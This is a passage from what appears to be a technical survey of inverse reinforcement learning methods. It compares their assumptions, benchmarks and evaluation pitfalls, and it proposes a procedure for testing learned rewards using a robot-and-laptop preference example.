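A learner that knows the policies and dynamics exactly can sometimes measure the set of remaining rewards without a prior. In the investment model studied by Rolland and colleagues, the reward could still vary in 248 independent directions, one of which was adding a constant, which is harmless. Two experts were still enough to predict the firm's behaviour elsewhere, so we can't tell from the size of the set alone whether the ambiguity matters.

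*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) instead calculates the exact centre of the set in 10 by 10 grids. The centre is a reasonable single choice when nothing favours one reward over another, but a narrow set and a wide one can have the same centre.

### How the methods compare

The following methods differ mainly in what someone has to supply and how much the researcher has to know already.

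| Method | Who supplies what | Ambiguity it can remove | What must be known | Guarantee | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several environments (Rolland and colleagues) | Experts with the same reward supply behaviour | Shaping that fits only one environment | Dynamics, discount factors, noise level and full policies | The exact reward up to a constant, if the rank condition holds | Grid worlds and an investment model |
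| Targeted demonstrations (Merker and colleagues) | A person demonstrates a feature that the robot names | Whether the person neglected the feature or doesn't care about it | Candidate features and their typical variation | None for the reward | Simulated arm; 12 people with a real arm |
| Given formula (Djeumou and colleagues) | A person writes a rule in LTL and sets a required probability | Policies that break the rule, but not necessarily rewards | A model of the environment, reward features and propositions | A locally optimal policy | Mazes, pursuit games and a simulated ground robot |
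| Learned formula (Cho and colleagues) | A search finds a rule that fits the demonstrations | Which rule explains the reward that the expert gave up | The task reward and relevant features | None after a limited number of rounds | Four simulated tasks and a real arm |
| Relevance mask (Hwang and colleagues) | A person gives an instruction and a language model makes the mask | Dependence on irrelevant parts of the state | The meaning of each part of the state | None | Simulated preferences and a real arm |
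| Reward code (Sapora and colleagues) | A language model writes programs that fit the demonstrations | Rewards that are hard to write as short programs | A state that code can read, and examples of non-expert behaviour | None | Grid worlds, simulated bodies and phone tasks |

The strongest guarantee requires the most prior knowledge. The language-based methods require much less from the user, but they rely on a model's judgement and are supported only by experiments.

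Ranking these methods by their published percentages would be a mistake because the percentages are measured on different scales. Even within one paper, Masked IRL improved win rate by up to 15% and regret by up to 44.8%, but a random reward already wins about half of all pairs, whereas regret can fall to zero. Merker and colleagues divide true reward by its range across the test trajectories, so adding one trajectory with a much lower reward to the test set would make every improvement look smaller.

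Even the size of a reported reduction can be unclear. Cho and colleagues report a violation rate of 32.5%, which they call 50.4% lower than the best baseline's. The baseline's rate would be 65.5% if they mean a relative reduction and 82.9% if they mean percentage points.

The researchers also usually decide what the true reward is and which features the methods receive, as in the studies by Hwang, Merker, Cho and their colleagues. Knowing the true reward lets them calculate errors, and sharing features makes comparisons within a study fairer. Cho and colleagues also gave the IRL baselines extra features to help them learn the task reward. But such tests only show whether a method can recover a preference that the chosen features can express. A preference for keeping the mug away from the laptop only while the laptop is open might not fit any of these feature sets.

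### Benchmarks of reward recovery

A shared benchmark removes some of these differences. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reran a benchmark from the 2019 study that learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps. Its random grid worlds have 14 by 14 open squares, seven of which carry rewards. The simulated demonstrators include optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, with noisy versions of each. A planner finds the best policy for the inferred reward, and the score is that policy's true return as a percentage of the best possible. Because the planner is optimal, poor policy training can't lower the score, but planning in the world where the demonstrator acted doesn't test whether the reward transfers to other worlds.

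"Reward recovery" can mean different things. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses the term for success in a maze and the number of kitchen subtasks completed. For two harder tasks, it tests whether the learned reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. These results show that the reward is useful, which is weaker than showing that it matches the true reward.

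*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) includes a more demanding test, in which the learned reward has to work under new dynamics. Its experiments cover five simulated locomotion tasks and four robotics tasks. Three of the robotics tasks have only one expert trajectory each, so the learner has to rely heavily on its other assumptions.

Some work compares the inferred reward directly with the true one. *IR³* (2026) infers the reward that shaped a language model's behaviour during training. The researchers train the language model with one of five existing reward models, then compare the inferred reward with the one they used. The known reward is more complex than a sum of a few features, although it still comes from a model rather than a person.

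A recovery score can also depend on a convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) defines recovery relative to a normalisation, such as setting in advance the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. This fixes the one number per state that shaping leaves free, so only one reward function counts as correct. If the person's real reward for the anchor action varies between states, the learner can estimate that function perfectly and still not have the person's reward.

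### Temporal logic and language on the same task

None of the six methods in the comparison table was tested with both a formula and an instruction on the same reward-learning task. A calculation with the two kinds of room shows why such a test would be informative. When the recordings required the laptop and person weights to add up to 2, the mask for "Stay away from the laptop" left (2, 0) as the only possible pair.

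We can instead replace the mask with a formula that forbids the robot from ever going near the laptop, and require it to hold with probability at least 0.8 in the new room. If the policy must be a softmax of the reward, the laptop weight has to exceed the person weight by at least 1.39. Any laptop weight of 1.69 or more then fits, including (5, −3), for someone who strongly dislikes having the mug close. The formula leaves many more possible rewards than the mask, but if the true weights are (1.8, 0.2), it keeps the true reward while the mask excludes it.

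Language models could also connect the two approaches by translating an instruction into a formula. *T3 Planner* (2025) has Gemini 2.5 Pro translate instructions into signal temporal logic, and people trained in formal methods check the syntax and meaning. It uses the formulas to plan a robot's motion, so it doesn't need to infer a reward. *RM-VLM* (2026) turns task descriptions into reward machines, which are automata that assign rewards as a task progresses. Other papers focus on the translation itself. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) aims for a statistical guarantee that the translation is correct, and *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) provides a benchmark.

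For reward learning, a good translation has to be right about behaviour that the demonstrations don't show. "Keep off the gravel until you reach the goal" could become a formula with "until" or "weak until", and no successful demonstration can show which is right. A translation test should therefore include trajectories that separate plausible formulas, and the speaker should judge which are acceptable.

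### A test procedure

Before training, an evaluator can write down several rewards that could explain the demonstrations, find scenes where they predict different behaviour, and collect demonstrations there to hold out. If the true weights are (2, 0), each demonstration from the new room multiplies the odds against (1, 1) by about 1.4 on average, so nine would typically give odds of 20 to 1. The evaluator should use a separate set of demonstrations to choose settings such as the weight of a masking loss.

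The next check is to train the learner from several starting points that are far apart. In the mug example, ten runs that start with the laptop penalty and the person bonus near zero will all end with about 1.55 for each. A run that starts with a penalty of 2 and a bonus of 0 ends with 2.55 and 0.55. If runs fit equally well but disagree, that proves ambiguity remains, whereas agreement may only reflect a shared starting point or a shared bias. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when different methods arrive at similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be right. Such agreement is better evidence if the methods don't all use the same mask or language model.

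Researchers can then compare the learned rewards with one another by calculating EPIC or STARC distances on a mixture of expert, random and exploratory behaviour. As a check, a shaped copy of a reward should come out close to the original. They can also find the trajectory that each reward scores highest in each held-out scene. Where these trajectories differ, they can ask the person whose preferences the robot is meant to learn to choose between them. This tests the rewards without requiring a known true reward.

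A useful comparison is to repeat the training without the side information, and again with side information that is deliberately wrong. For someone whose true weights are (2, 0), a learner that starts from zero would learn (1, 1) without a mask and (0, 2) with a wrong mask that keeps only the person. Both fit the old rooms as well as the true weights do. If a wrong mask also scores as well as the right one in the held-out scenes, those scenes can't be used to detect an error in the mask. Random masks with the same number of zeros as the real ones provide another comparison. If they improve the results as much as the real masks, the gain comes from making the reward simpler, not from what the person said.

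Finally, researchers can test each learned reward by changing the dynamics and the discount factor and training a new policy on it from scratch. Reusing the policy from the original training could hide a bad reward, as it did with adversarial IRL. In a simulation with a known true reward, training on that reward as well shows how much of any failure comes from the training algorithm. If the robot will later use the reward without its formula, the test should leave the formula out too.
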